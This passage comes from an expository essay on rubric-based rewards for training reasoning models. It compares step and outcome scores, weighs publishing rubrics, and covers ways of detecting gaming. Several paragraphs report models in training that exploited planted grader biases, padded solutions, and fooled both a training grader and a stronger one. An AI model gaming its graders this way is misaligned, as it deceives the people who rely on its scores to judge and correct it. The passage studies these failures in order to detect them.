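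Jia and colleagues also proved that progress, measured with any fixed solver, is a sound reward for steps, whereas the chance of success can lead to a worse result. Rewarding the chance of success can encourage padding, because a useless step that leaves the chance at 0.8 adds another 0.8 to the total reward. The same step adds nothing to a total of progress scores.

Experiments give step scores more support, at least for some training methods. When Lightman and colleagues trained scorers to choose among 500 solutions, step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data. That comparison concerns choosing solutions, not training a solver. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, trained solvers that answer medical questions over several turns of searching for evidence. A model grader applied 15 criteria, such as whether the solver assessed the evidence it found. The table gives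 average accuracy on seven benchmarks, with and without earlier training on example solutions by DeepSeek-R1:

| Reward | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 1.7 billion, with examples | 4 billion, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 41.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 57.4 |
| Final answer and one process score | 41.5 | 56.8 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Final answer and step scores | 47.8 | 61.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 |

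Without the examples, step scores added 6.8 and 4.7 points to training on final answers, while a single process score added almost nothing. With the examples, the gain from step scores fell to 1.1 and 2.1 points. Step scores seem to help most when a solver hasn't already learned a good procedure.

Training on step-wise scores may help more with longer problems. In the maths experiments by Xie and colleagues, it beat training on a single rubric score by 0.7 points on the 20% of Olympiad problems with the shortest responses, and by 13.4 points on the 20% with the longest. But the solutions averaged fewer than four numbered steps on every benchmark, so this is weak evidence about agents that work for hundreds of steps.

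Jia and colleagues would attribute such gains to the training algorithm rather than to a lack of information in the outcomes. Standard methods spread one reward over every token, which wastes information that a better algorithm might recover. Outcomes may therefore contain enough information in principle, even if step scores help current algorithms.

### Whether to publish the rubric

Publishing a rubric lets outsiders repeat the grading, find mistakes and argue about the criteria. It also lets developers train on it. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, treat a published benchmark as an incentive and calculate how much weight its items should have once laboratories respond. In their simplest case, with a single item, the best weight is:

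*w* × *x* / (*x* + *rs*)

where *w* is the item's value to society, *x* is how easily effort improves it, *s* is the noise in its score and *r* is the laboratory's aversion to risk. If *x* equals *rs*, the item should get only half the weight that its value suggests. For a process rubric, this means giving less weight to criteria that graders apply erratically, even if they are important. An item that is easy to improve but worth nothing, such as the number of steps, should get no weight.

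Keeping the rubric secret makes it harder to target, but outsiders then can't tell whether a low score reflects poor work or a bad criterion. Secrecy also offers little protection if a developer can submit many solutions and see the scores. Reinforcement learning works from scores alone, so a model can adapt to a rubric it has never seen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in model graders. Models in training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 updates.

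One compromise is to publish the general rules and change the problems. An organiser can keep each problem and its marking scheme secret until the grading is over, then release both so that others can check the marks. First Proof uses new problems in each batch for this reason, and Olympiads have always done so. New problems prevent a model from memorising a scheme, but they don't stop it from learning habits that earn marks on any problem, such as padding or sounding confident. They also take experts time to write, and a rise in scores may mean only that the new set is easier.

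A second safeguard is to test the model with a grader that it didn't train on. Every 20 updates, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores the same responses with both the training grader and a stronger model from a different family. A constant gap between their scores may mean only that one grader is more lenient, but a growing gap suggests that the model is fitting its responses to the training grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. A panel this strict can fail to credit good work, as the unanimous panel on ProofBench did.

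A new grader can't correct a bad rubric, however. *Checking the Checkers* describes a medical experiment in which the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65% when the training grader was weak. A strong grader prevented that trend, and the trained model met more of the criteria, but judges who compared the responses without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4% of the prompts. Graders from different families can also share a weakness. In another experiment, some models learned to write responses that fooled both the training grader and a stronger one.

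Programs can also help look for gaming. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a tool that searches a training run's records for signs of gaming. In the experiment with planted biases, an auditing agent that knew nothing about the grader flagged all six runs in which models had exploited a bias.

People can notice faults that neither the rubric nor the program covers, if they read enough solutions. If 5% of a model's solutions exploit the grader, an auditor who reads 20 at random has a 64% chance of seeing at least one, and must read 59 for a 95% chance. The auditor also has to recognise the problem, which is easier before seeing the grader's mark.

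An experienced evaluator from the QED-Nano team read a sample of the model's proofs and found no clear evidence of gaming. The evaluator agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's grades on most problems, though Gemini's were occasionally a little more generous. They differed substantially on a long computation for the second problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which the evaluator rejected because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. Qu and colleagues don't regard this as gaming, because other models often took a similar approach. They publish the problems, proofs and comments for the graded examples, so readers can check both the evaluator's and Gemini's judgement.
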